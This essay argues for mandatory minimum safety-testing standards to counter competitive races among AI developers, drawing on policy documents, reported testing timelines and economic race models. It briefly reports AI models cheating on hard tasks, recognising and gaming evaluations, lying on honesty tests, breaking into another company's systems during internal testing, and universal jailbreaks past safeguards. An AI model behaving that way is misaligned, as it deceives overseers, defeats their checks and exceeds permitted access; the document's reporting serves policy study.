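# Mandatory minimum testing standards as a remedy for races that cut AI safety

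## What is a minimum testing standard, and what is it meant to fix?

A minimum testing standard, or testing floor, is a rule that sets the least safety testing every competitor must complete before releasing or deploying an AI system. Supporters propose it as a remedy for a race to the bottom, in which each developer or army cuts its safety work because its rivals do or might, and all end up worse off.

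In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, explains the problem with a story about two companies. Company A spends six months testing its new model. Company B spends three, launches first and takes market share from A. In the next round A also tests for three months, and after that the period shrinks to two months, then one. Neither company wants to ship a dangerous model. A shortens its tests because it loses customers when it tests for longer than B, and it could go back to six months if B had to test for six months too. Bores told this story to win support for the RAISE Act, a New York law on the largest AI developers, which he sponsored and the governor signed in December 2025.

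Bores took his remedy from cybersecurity. New York requires companies that handle consumers' data to maintain reasonable security, and the state's attorney general can sue those that don't. A company that pays for security therefore has less reason to fear that a careless rival will undercut it.

### What testing involves and what it costs

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, run several kinds of tests on a new model. Capability tests measure what the model can do without restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices simulate the key steps of a biological attack with and without the model's help, and testers measure how much the model raises their success rate. Tests of hacking skill can be more direct. In one described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company gave its Astra model 20 recently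 disclosed flaws in V8, a piece of browser software, and measured how often the model turned them into working attacks. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and they filter and monitor its answers. Red teams, which are people or programs that play the attacker, then try to get past these safeguards. They most want to find a universal jailbreak, a trick that works on many forbidden requests without being redesigned for each one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the best universal jailbreak that automated red-teaming found let an attacker solve 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards on. After OpenAI added protections, the same attack solved none of them.

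*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research group FAR.AI, argues for testing both capabilities and safeguards. A model may look safe only because it is weak, so testing it doesn't show whether its safeguards would hold on a stronger successor. If the safeguards look strong but nobody has measured the model's capabilities, nobody knows how much damage an attacker could do after getting past them. Some products now depend on the distinction between capabilities and safeguards. Anthropic releases the same model as Claude Fable 5.1, which is available for general use, and as Claude Mythos 5.1, which is available directly only to vetted users. The two differ in how strict their safeguards are in fields such as biology and cybersecurity.

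Other tests involve no attacker and examine what the model does of its own accord, such as whether it cheats when a task is very hard. OpenAI planted tempting targets around such tasks and found that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, pursued them in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did.

All this takes time, people and computing power. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks in the summer of 2026 while it strengthened and tested protections. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. Four private red-teaming organisations worked on GPT-5.6 for more than a month, in addition to OpenAI's own staff and the UK's AI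 Security Institute, a government testing body. OpenAI also spent the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip on the automated search for jailbreaks. A thousand such chips running continuously would take about a month to do that much work.

Testing a model costs little compared with training it. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes evaluation as looking like a rounding error beside a training bill of $50 million to $100 million. It puts one large comparison of nine models on nine sets of test tasks at about $40,000, or about $320,000 if the testers run everything eight times to check whether the results hold up. At the price the article assumes for a newer and faster chip, $2.50 an hour, renting the chips for OpenAI's whole jailbreak search would cost less than $2 million. The hardest hacking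 tests also need unpublished software flaws, and one of those can cost $50,000 to $100,000, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

The firm probably loses more from what it forgoes than from what it spends on testing. Chips used for safety work can't also serve customers or train the next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which models how a developer divides its chips, starts from a split of 50 percent for capability research, 45 percent for customers and 5 percent for safety research. A finished model also earns nothing while it is being tested, and a rival's may be on sale during that time. Company A loses because of this delay, so it would still lose under a standard that made every firm spend the same amount but let some finish sooner.

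### Why firms test too little

The firm pays these costs itself, but if it releases a bad model, much of the harm falls on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, gives the example of people who appear in faked intimate images. Economists call harm to people other than those who cause it an externality. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), compared such harms from AI to pollution.

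That earlier edition also drew on experience in other industries, where firms under strong competition tend to spend too little on safety if fixed costs are high, each further sale costs little, and the product gains value as more people use it. General-purpose AI meets these conditions, though direct studies of safety spending in the AI market were lacking when the report came out. Companies also have a reason to invest in safety, because releasing a risky model may lose them their users' trust. The strength of that incentive depends on whether anyone can connect the harm with the product, and the 2026 edition singles out diffuse, delayed and hard-to-trace harms as the ones that give firms least reason to invest.

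Reputation and liability do not work at all against the most extreme harms. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, observed that developers could earn trillions from an AI able to automate the whole economy, yet would never answer for the deaths if the same AI escaped control and wiped people out. The expert called this "privatized profits but socialized harms". *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) derives a possible shortfall in safety investment even for everyday errors, because a model's provider does not collect the full benefit of making it safer.

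The externality and the race are separate problems. A developer with no rivals might still test less than the public would want, since it does not bear the public's losses. Competition adds a second problem, because even a developer that is willing to test more loses customers to its rivals. A minimum standard can address both. Every developer bears the same delay, so A no longer falls behind B by being cautious, and the regulator can set the level to account for harm to outsiders that the firms ignore. The effect depends heavily on that level. A three-month minimum would stop testing from falling to two months and then one, but it would give A no new reason to return to six.

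### Four duties that often pass for one

People who call for "safety standards" may mean any of four duties, each of which would have affected Company B quite differently.

A duty to publish a safety plan would have required B to describe its testing, but B could have complied by publishing a plan to test for three months and following it. Customers and journalists would have learned how B tests, and their pressure might have led B to change its testing, but A would still have come second.

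A duty to test would have required B to run certain tests, spend a certain amount of time on them or test to a certain quality. This is the testing floor in the strict sense. On its own, it would still let B release the model after a bad result.

Requiring AI companies to let outsiders test their models moves some of the testing away from the companies, which have the most to gain from a good result. Outside testing now depends largely on the companies' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Axios that testers have to stay on good terms with the companies because the companies give access voluntarily. Testers who get access may still not produce an assessment. According to the system card that miclchen quotes, the testing company Apollo Research received early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in late January 2026, expected the necessary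 experiments to take significant time, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on February 5. A worrying result may not stop a launch either. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones it heard about and launched the model, although the institute expected more testing to find similar ones.

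A release gate forbids release until the model has passed a stated test or an authority has agreed. Of the four, only a gate would have kept B's model off the market after a bad result. Leading developers have written gates for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares company policies, all of which set conditions under which the developer halts development or deployment. OpenAI delayed Astra under such a policy after concluding that the model reached the highest cybersecurity risk level in its own framework. But OpenAI judged for itself when its safeguards were good enough, and a company can rewrite its policy. A legal gate can take away either of those powers.

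Actual laws mix the duties. As Bores described the RAISE bill before it became law, developers would have to publish a safety plan and follow it, disclose serious incidents, and hold back any model that their own tests found to carry an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. His summary contains no minimum length or depth of testing, so Company B, with its three months of testing, might well have complied. The sponsors' announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), still hailed "a new floor for AI safety", using "floor" in a broader sense than it has in the economics of the race.

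A standard also has to set the point by which a model must be tested. Developers run new models internally before selling them, and things can go wrong at that stage. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was still testing them. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable model with bad aims could already do harm during training or internal tests. A rule can address part of this concern by treating internal use as deployment, but it would have to cover training to address the rest.

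### How a floor differs from a speed limit

In September 2026, five state legislators called on the frontier developers to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify, and to work together until progress on safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). That framework would limit the speed of development, whereas a minimum testing standard governs what a developer does before each release. A testing standard doesn't limit how soon a stronger model may follow, because the company can train the next model while the current one is being tested. An agreement on pace could slow every developer and still let each of them test badly.

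Testing and slowing down overlap because long tests delay releases, but slowing down is no substitute for testing. In the model used in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, part of the danger comes with each step up in capability, regardless of how fast developers take it. Slower research leaves more time to learn before the next step, but it also prolongs whatever dangers exist at the current level.

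### Who proposes floors, and where

Legislatures can write a minimum testing standard into national law, and courts can enforce it. Rival armed forces can adopt one as a norm, though no authority above states can punish a breach. Developers can also agree on one among themselves if antitrust law allows it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) relayed a CNN report that leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed such a body in July 2026, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

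Analysts with different fears support the remedy. Paul Scharre, a security analyst, warned in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that armed forces rushing to field AI could skimp on testing, and that the resulting accidents could cause unintended escalation. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, worry more that developers will lose control of a very capable model. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether developers lose control depends on how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing "(or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong.

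In both accounts, the disaster is an accident that more patience might have prevented, and it can begin with a rival's system. An army gains little from testing its own weapons thoroughly if the other side's weapons malfunction and start a war. Similarly, a laboratory's care with its own models doesn't protect it if a rival loses control of a model. So armies and laboratories both have reason to want a standard that also binds their rivals.

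Scharre and alignment researchers have different reasons to doubt the tests themselves. Scharre worries about brittle systems that fail in conditions their testers did not try, and realistic trials can expose many of these failures. Alignment researchers face models that, as Chan told Axios, increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise when someone is evaluating them. Three more months of the same tests may reveal very little about such a model.

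## Does competition really shorten safety testing?

In Bores's story, Company A shortens its tests because Company B keeps launching first. It is harder to tell whether real developers do the same, because they often don't disclose how long they tested a model, and tests can shrink for reasons unrelated to rivals. Companies have said openly that competition limits what they will promise, but the evidence that it has also shortened their tests is weaker and partly contradictory.

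### What testers have reported

The best-known report of shortened testing appeared in the Financial Times in April 2025. Eight people, a mix of OpenAI staff and outside testers, said they now had "just days" for evaluations that used to take several months (TechBriefly, *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns*, 2025). The newspaper reported that OpenAI tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023 but gave testers only days to evaluate o3. The sources attributed the hurry to competition from companies such as Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the shorter testing reckless and said that "this is when we should be more cautious, not less" (City AM, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*).

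The sources also described shallower tests. Testers can check how far a model could help someone build a biological weapon by first training it further on specialist data, which may bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss. OpenAI had committed to such tests but had run them only on older, less capable models. It also tested "checkpoints", versions of a model still in development. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

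In Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), lawyers suing OpenAI over a user's death allege that its chief executive, Sam Altman, feared falling behind, overruled the safety team and squeezed months of testing into a single week before GPT-4o's launch in May 2024. Earlier complaints, described in IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*, allege that he ordered the model released on May 13 because he had learned that Google would unveil its Gemini model on May 14. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. OpenAI says outside red-teamers were working from early March, some ten weeks before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the red-teamers spent those weeks on early versions and the final version was tested for only a week.

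More than a year after the Financial Times report, some outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. More time would not have solved all their problems, because testers often share one connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can run a large test. Lawrence Chan blamed both the short windows and the tight caps on the testers' dependence on the companies' goodwill. Testers would depend on that goodwill even if a developer had no rivals.

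Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, that outside evaluators get days rather than weeks, though they noted longer periods in some recent evaluations. They point out that a longer period means more work for the developer's staff, who have to oversee the evaluation, and can interfere with the release schedule.

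Few figures exist to check these accounts against. The most useful public list comes from miclchen, who had an AI model gather testing durations from developers' and testers' reports, then spot-checked the results. The list omits models for which nobody disclosed a duration. But it covers several successive models for each of two tester-developer pairs, which allows a fairer comparison than GPT-4 against o3.

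| Outside tester | Model | Launch | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | OpenAI o1-preview | September 2024 | 6 days |
| METR | OpenAI GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 7 days |
| METR | OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| METR | OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | three weeks |
| METR | OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | two weeks |
| UK AI Security Institute | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | less than a week |
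| UK AI Security Institute | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 8 days |
| UK AI Security Institute | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3 working days |

METR's time with OpenAI's models more than tripled between September 2024 and August 2025, and the Financial Times published its report in the middle of that rise. METR had at least two weeks with o3, which the newspaper's sources had days to evaluate. The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from eight days to three working days in under three months. OpenAI and Anthropic compete in the same market, so rivalry alone can't explain why METR's time rose while the UK institute's fell. These figures exclude the developers' own testing. Even METR's three weeks on GPT-5 fell short of the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

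The number of days spent testing also doesn't always show what was tested. The UK institute found a universal jailbreak in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

Developers sometimes give a tester no time with a model before release, and haste may have little to do with it. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not let the UK institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although it gave similar American organisations access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* links the decision to fears of protectionism among American developers. In June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's previous models.

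### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' written policies are better evidence than leaked accounts of testing schedules, because companies state in them how rivals affect their decisions. Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published a new version of its policy for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. The company wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

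Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that a rival has released such a system. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of risk, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". OpenAI reasons that a careless rival raises the danger in the world and limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce it. For example, if a criminal can get the same help from another company's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by refusing.

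The clause loosens OpenAI's own requirements for release but doesn't change its duty to test. It still gives the least careful developer some influence over how careful OpenAI must be, since "more protective" could mean only slightly more protective. OpenAI may yet change the clause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

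Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. That commitment did not depend on what other developers did, although Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it if they failed to adopt similar ones, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by someone at the company. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals. It also recommends more ambitious measures for the whole industry, but adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

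Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has a clear lead, it will delay the model until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes the lead is significant. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will delay its own until its protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, which is the situation a testing floor is meant to fix. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to.

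The company says it faces a collective action problem. If one developer paused to add protections while others moved ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet and says it is preparing for a situation that looks likely. It also had reasons for the change unrelated to rivals. In the post announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) complained that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the security the old policy called for might also have been impossible for any company to achieve alone.

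Competition can distort testing without shortening it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. Under that policy, a finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a ruinous slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky said this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. But a company under such pressure could test for as long as before and still interpret the results too leniently, and the length of testing wouldn't reveal this.

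These statements matter more to the case for a testing floor than the record of testing times. A floor could help even if no developer has cut its tests so far, provided that developers would be more cautious if their rivals had to be. Anthropic has written that its caution depends partly on its rivals' caution.

### The race to the top

Competition might also improve safety. When Anthropic published its first policy, it hoped to start a "race to the top", in which developers feel pressure to strengthen their safeguards because others have done so. This partly happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months, and some companies followed Anthropic in building filters against requests for help with biological weapons. Under its current policy, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match a competitor's protection if it is significantly better and Anthropic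 could match it at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

Customers add to the pressure. A business will complain if its coding assistant lies about having finished a job, and a rival that fixes the fault can win that customer. Users may also reward a company for taking a stand. Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in early 2026, after the company refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. But those users were responding to a very public quarrel, and testing is mostly invisible. Even customers who notice that a model is unreliable have no easy way to tell that its developer spent three fewer days testing it for dangerous biological knowledge.

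Critics of the thesis stress that safety practices spread unevenly. Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic. Gallagher, writing about findings from the Midas Project, which tracks company safety policies, reports that xAI released its full framework six months after its own deadline. The framework barred xAI from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on a certain honesty test. A week later, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on that test, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Even if most developers improve, the public is still exposed to the one that doesn't, and the others still have to compete with it.

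Gallagher concludes that Anthropic's old policy failed because it bound only Anthropic. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats from advanced AI, blames the companies themselves for the race. He told Axios that they had stalled regulation for years when they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

### Developers that slowed down or tested more

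In August 2026 OpenAI accepted delays that Company A in the story could not risk. On August 7 it announced that it was slowing the release of Astra. Later that month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it disclosed that it had also paused one stage of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It said its new security standards came at "great cost and delays to frontier research". According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never paused any part of its development over safety concerns before.

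OpenAI slowed down, but its closest rival, Anthropic, did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said days earlier that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, and that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. The simplest theory of the race predicts that OpenAI would have kept going.

OpenAI had strong reasons to slow down, including the recent Hugging Face break-in and the requirements of its own framework. Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The delay was also short. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after it announced the slowdown. A developer may be able to withstand a delay of a few weeks but not one of six months,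 and Freedman expected market pressure to partly determine how long such efforts last.

Some tests have also become more thorough. OpenAI called its work on GPT-5.6's safeguards "more intensive than for any earlier release" (quoted in thezvi, *GPT-5.6*). METR (2026) received a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual guardrails, along with the model's raw written reasoning and information about incidents inside the company. METR welcomed this access but noted that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. For Astra, according to its safety overview, OpenAI added an alignment evaluation that could stop its own staff from using the model.

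### Separating competition from other causes

A developer that tests one model for three weeks and the next for one may be responding to pressure from a rival. But the second model may be a small update that needs less scrutiny, or better tools may have let the developer do the same testing in less time. OpenAI gave a combination of these last two reasons in 2025, saying that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. It has since argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers must combine testing before release with close monitoring afterwards. A company that took this view might reasonably shift some effort from testing before launch to monitoring after it.

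Some apparent cuts in testing are attempts to test better. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between comprehensive assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six, explaining that the shorter interval had forced its teams to favor frequent evaluations over more thorough ones. Counting days of testing can also miss effort, since it would barely reflect the 700,000 chip-hours that OpenAI used to search GPT-5.6 for jailbreaks.

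Faster release cycles are not a fully separate explanation either, because developers may release models more often to keep up with rivals. If so, a researcher who compared only models with similar release cycles would remove part of the effect under study. A more informative study would compare releases by one developer that brought similar gains in capability, some made when a rival was about to launch and others when none was. If tests were shorter only when a rival was close to launching, better tools would be an unlikely explanation. The study would need the hours of work, computing power and list of tests for each release, which developers don't routinely publish.

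Experiments can isolate the effect of competition. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) matched participants in pairs and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. Anthropic's policy follows a similar pattern, since its promise to delay as a leader applies only while it believes it has a significant lead. But people in a game have no customers to lose after an accident and no staff who might resign, so the size of the effect in the experiment is a poor guide to its size in a company.

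The lawsuits against OpenAI may produce more direct evidence. The lawyer in another wrongful-death case told Fortune (2025) that the trial would address whether OpenAI rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market "to try to win the AI race". Internal schedules and messages could show whether Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch because of Google's event, and which tests OpenAI had planned for the days it lost by launching earlier.

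## When does a minimum standard remove the penalty for caution?

In Bores's story, Company A loses customers whenever it tests longer than Company B. Economists have built mathematical models of such races, which show when a shared minimum standard would remove A's loss, when a credible promise would work as well, and when a standard would fail or backfire. The models use assumed numbers, so they illustrate the incentives but don't forecast what real companies will do.

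*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), presents an early model in which safety slows each team. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), describes how it works. In this model, each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest performance wins the race, and the chance of a disaster is one minus the winner's safety.

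Suppose that team A has a capability of 1.8 and team B has 1.6. If both choose full safety, A performs at 0.8 and B at 0.6, so A wins and there is no danger. But B can reach 0.9 by cutting its safety to 0.7. B then wins, with a 30 percent chance of disaster, unless A cuts its safety too. If a rule forbids any safety level below 0.9, B can reach only 0.7, so A can keep full safety, which is more than the rule requires, and still win. A floor of 0.75 would be too low, because B could still reach 0.85 and overtake A.

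The teams in this model can't find out whether their technology is safe before they build it. Testing gives developers some of that knowledge but delays them, and a newer model covers this tradeoff.

### Release now or test first

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two equally strong firms over two periods. Each firm can release its product immediately, or spend the first period testing it and release it in the second if the test finds no danger. An unsafe product does its harm in the period it is released, and the firm then withdraws it. In the simplest case, the tests find every unsafe product.

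The outcome depends on five quantities. Choi and colleagues measure all profits relative to the one-period profit of a safe product with no competitors, which they set at 1.

- λ (lambda) is the probability that a firm's product is unsafe.
- L is what releasing an unsafe product costs the firm, for example in damages. The harm to everyone else may be far larger.
- δ (delta) is the weight of second-period profits relative to first-period profits. At 1, the two periods count equally.
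- ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two products' risks. At 0 they are independent. At 1 the products are either both safe or both unsafe, as might happen if the firms built them with the same methods.
- k is the share of the second-period market that a firm keeps if it released first, its product proved safe and its rival then followed. It lies between ½ and 1, and a higher k means a larger first-mover advantage.

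The expected payoff from selling an untested product for one period is

Es = (1 − λ) − λL.

The product is either safe, with probability 1 − λ, and earns 1, or unsafe, with probability λ, and costs L. When Es is negative, early release loses |Es| on average, so a firm with no rival would always test first.

A firm that has a rival must also consider what it gains by getting ahead:

Ep = δ(1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ)(k − ½).

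The product (1 − λ)(1 − λ + ρλ) is the probability that both firms have safe products. The head start matters only then, because otherwise at most one firm sells in the second period. The last factor, k − ½, is the extra market share that the early firm keeps. Ep also equals what a cautious firm loses when its rival gets ahead, so it measures the penalty for caution.

If Ep is larger than |Es|, each firm does best by releasing at once, whatever its rival does. If Ep is smaller than half of |Es|, each does best by testing, whatever its rival does. Between those values, each firm does best by matching its rival. The lower threshold is half of |Es| because two firms that both release early split the market and therefore the expected loss, so each expects to lose less than if it released early alone. Choi and colleagues attribute the resulting race to the fear of missing out.

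### When a floor needs enforcement

Simple numbers show what a floor has to do in each case. Let L, δ and ρ all equal 1, and let a firm that releases first keep 90 percent of the market, so that k = 0.9. The formulas then give these expected profits for a 55 percent and a 60 percent chance that the products are unsafe:

| What the firms do | Profit at λ = 0.55 | Profit at λ = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
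| Both test first | 0.225 each | 0.20 each |
| Both release at once | 0.175 each | 0.10 each |
| One releases, the other tests: the firm that releases | 0.305 | 0.16 |
| One releases, the other tests: the firm that tests | 0.045 | 0.04 |

At λ = 0.55, a firm that releases alone expects to lose 0.10 in the first period. There is a 45 percent chance that both products are safe, in which case it keeps 90 percent of the second-period market. This adds 0.405 in expectation, for a total of 0.305. The firm that tested earns nothing in the first period and has a 45 percent chance of getting the other 10 percent of the market, which is worth 0.045. If its rival had also tested, it would have earned 0.225. The penalty for caution is the difference, 0.18.

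Both firms earn more if both test (0.225 each) than if both rush (0.175 each). But this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm earns more by rushing whether its rival tests (0.305 against 0.225) or rushes (0.175 against 0.045). A promise to test would not hold, since each firm would gain 0.08 by breaking it while the other kept it.

A minimum standard works here only if someone enforces it. The expected penalty for skipping the test, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, must exceed 0.08 to deter a firm whose rival complies. For example, a fine of 0.4 with a one-in-four chance of detection comes to 0.10, which is enough. But a firm that expects its rival to skip the test gains 0.13 by skipping it too, so the same fine would not deter it. The expected penalty must exceed 0.13 to make testing the better choice whatever its rival does.

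At λ = 0.60, a firm that expects its rival to test earns 0.20 by testing and 0.16 by rushing, so it has no reason to break a common standard that the other firm keeps. But if it expects its rival to rush, it earns 0.10 by rushing and 0.04 by testing. The firms can therefore settle into both testing or both rushing. They may end up rushing, which is worse for both, because they distrust each other. A firm will test if it believes there is at least a 60 percent chance that its rival will.

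Assurance can replace punishment in this situation. An industry agreement or a credible outside inspector might be enough, provided each firm can see that the other is testing. But the two columns differ by only five percentage points of risk, and real developers and regulators can't measure λ that finely. A regulator that relied on assurance alone could easily be facing the conditions in the first column, where each firm has a reason to cheat.

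In a third case, no minimum standard is needed. If λ rises to 0.70, a firm whose rival rushes earns 0.03 by testing and loses 0.05 by rushing too, so it does better to test. This might help explain why OpenAI slowed Astra in August 2026 although Anthropic did not pause. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had reason to think another accident was both more likely and more expensive.

The risks in these examples are very high because L is only 1, so an unsafe release costs the firm no more than it earns in one good period. If an unsafe release costs nine times as much, early release loses money on average once λ exceeds 10 percent. With the other numbers unchanged, each firm rushes whatever the other does until λ reaches about 13 percent. Between about 13 and 17 percent, both may still rush because they distrust each other.

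### Other ways to remove the penalty

The penalty depends strongly on how long a lead lasts. In the first column of the example, if the early firm keeps 60 percent of the market instead of 90, Ep drops from 0.18 to 0.045. That is less than half the expected loss from early release, so both firms test even without a rule.

Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a lasting lead in AI. Users supply data that improves the product, better internal models help a company build its next model, and customers who have adapted an AI agent to their habits find it hard to switch. They also cite Hagiu and Wright, who argue that the data advantage may be weak where rivals can get similar data or where more data soon stops helping. The case for a minimum standard is weaker in markets where customers readily move to a better product.

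Correlated risks make the race worse because similar products are more likely to both turn out safe, and a head start matters only if the rival also has a product to sell. If the two products' risks are independent, the first column's Ep falls to 0.081, and the firms move from the prisoner's dilemma to the case where assurance is enough.

A larger L also discourages rushing. In the first column, raising it from 1 to 1.5 makes testing the better choice for each firm, whatever its rival does. Choi and colleagues derive L = D/(1 + C) as the right level for a firm without competitors, where D is the total harm to society and C is the benefit to consumers from a safe product. If the harm is 10 and the consumer benefit is 1, the firm should pay 5. No liability rule can reach the right level for the most extreme harms.

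Even with liability at this level, two competing firms may rush when they would jointly do better by waiting. Choi and colleagues therefore also suggest public support for open-weight models, to give customers alternatives to the leader, and wider access to chips and data for academic researchers, to make AI systems less alike. They doubt that governments can change these conditions enough, especially where fear of missing out drives the race, and conclude that direct regulation based on risk may be justified.

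### When firms would rather not test, or wait too long

A floor doesn't always make the firms better off. Suppose the chance of an unsafe product is only 10 percent and L is again 1. If both firms release immediately, each earns 0.85. If both test first, each earns only 0.45, because they give up a period of sales. Racing doesn't leave the firms worse off in this case, so they would oppose the floor. It could still benefit the public, at the firms' expense, if an unsafe product would do great harm to outsiders.

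Less accurate tests also weaken the firms' reasons to accept a minimum standard. If tests find only 90 percent of unsafe products and λ = 0.55, each firm earns about 0.173 when both test, slightly less than the 0.175 it earns when both rush. Releasing a product reveals whether it is safe, while an imperfect test sometimes misses the danger. Choi and colleagues show that the public is still better off if neither firm releases early, as long as the potential harm is large and later periods don't count for much more than the first.

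Competition can make firms wait longer than is in their own interest when tests are poor, the products share the same risks and being first brings little. Each firm then hopes that its rival will release first and reveal whether such products are safe. In one example, there is a 62 percent chance that the products are unsafe, tests detect 70 percent of unsafe products, and a first mover keeps only 60 percent of the market, with L, δ and ρ still at 1. If both firms release at once, each earns 0.07. If only one releases, it loses 0.012, while its rival waits and earns 0.152. So neither releases in the first period, and each earns about 0.032, less than half of what it would earn if both released at once.

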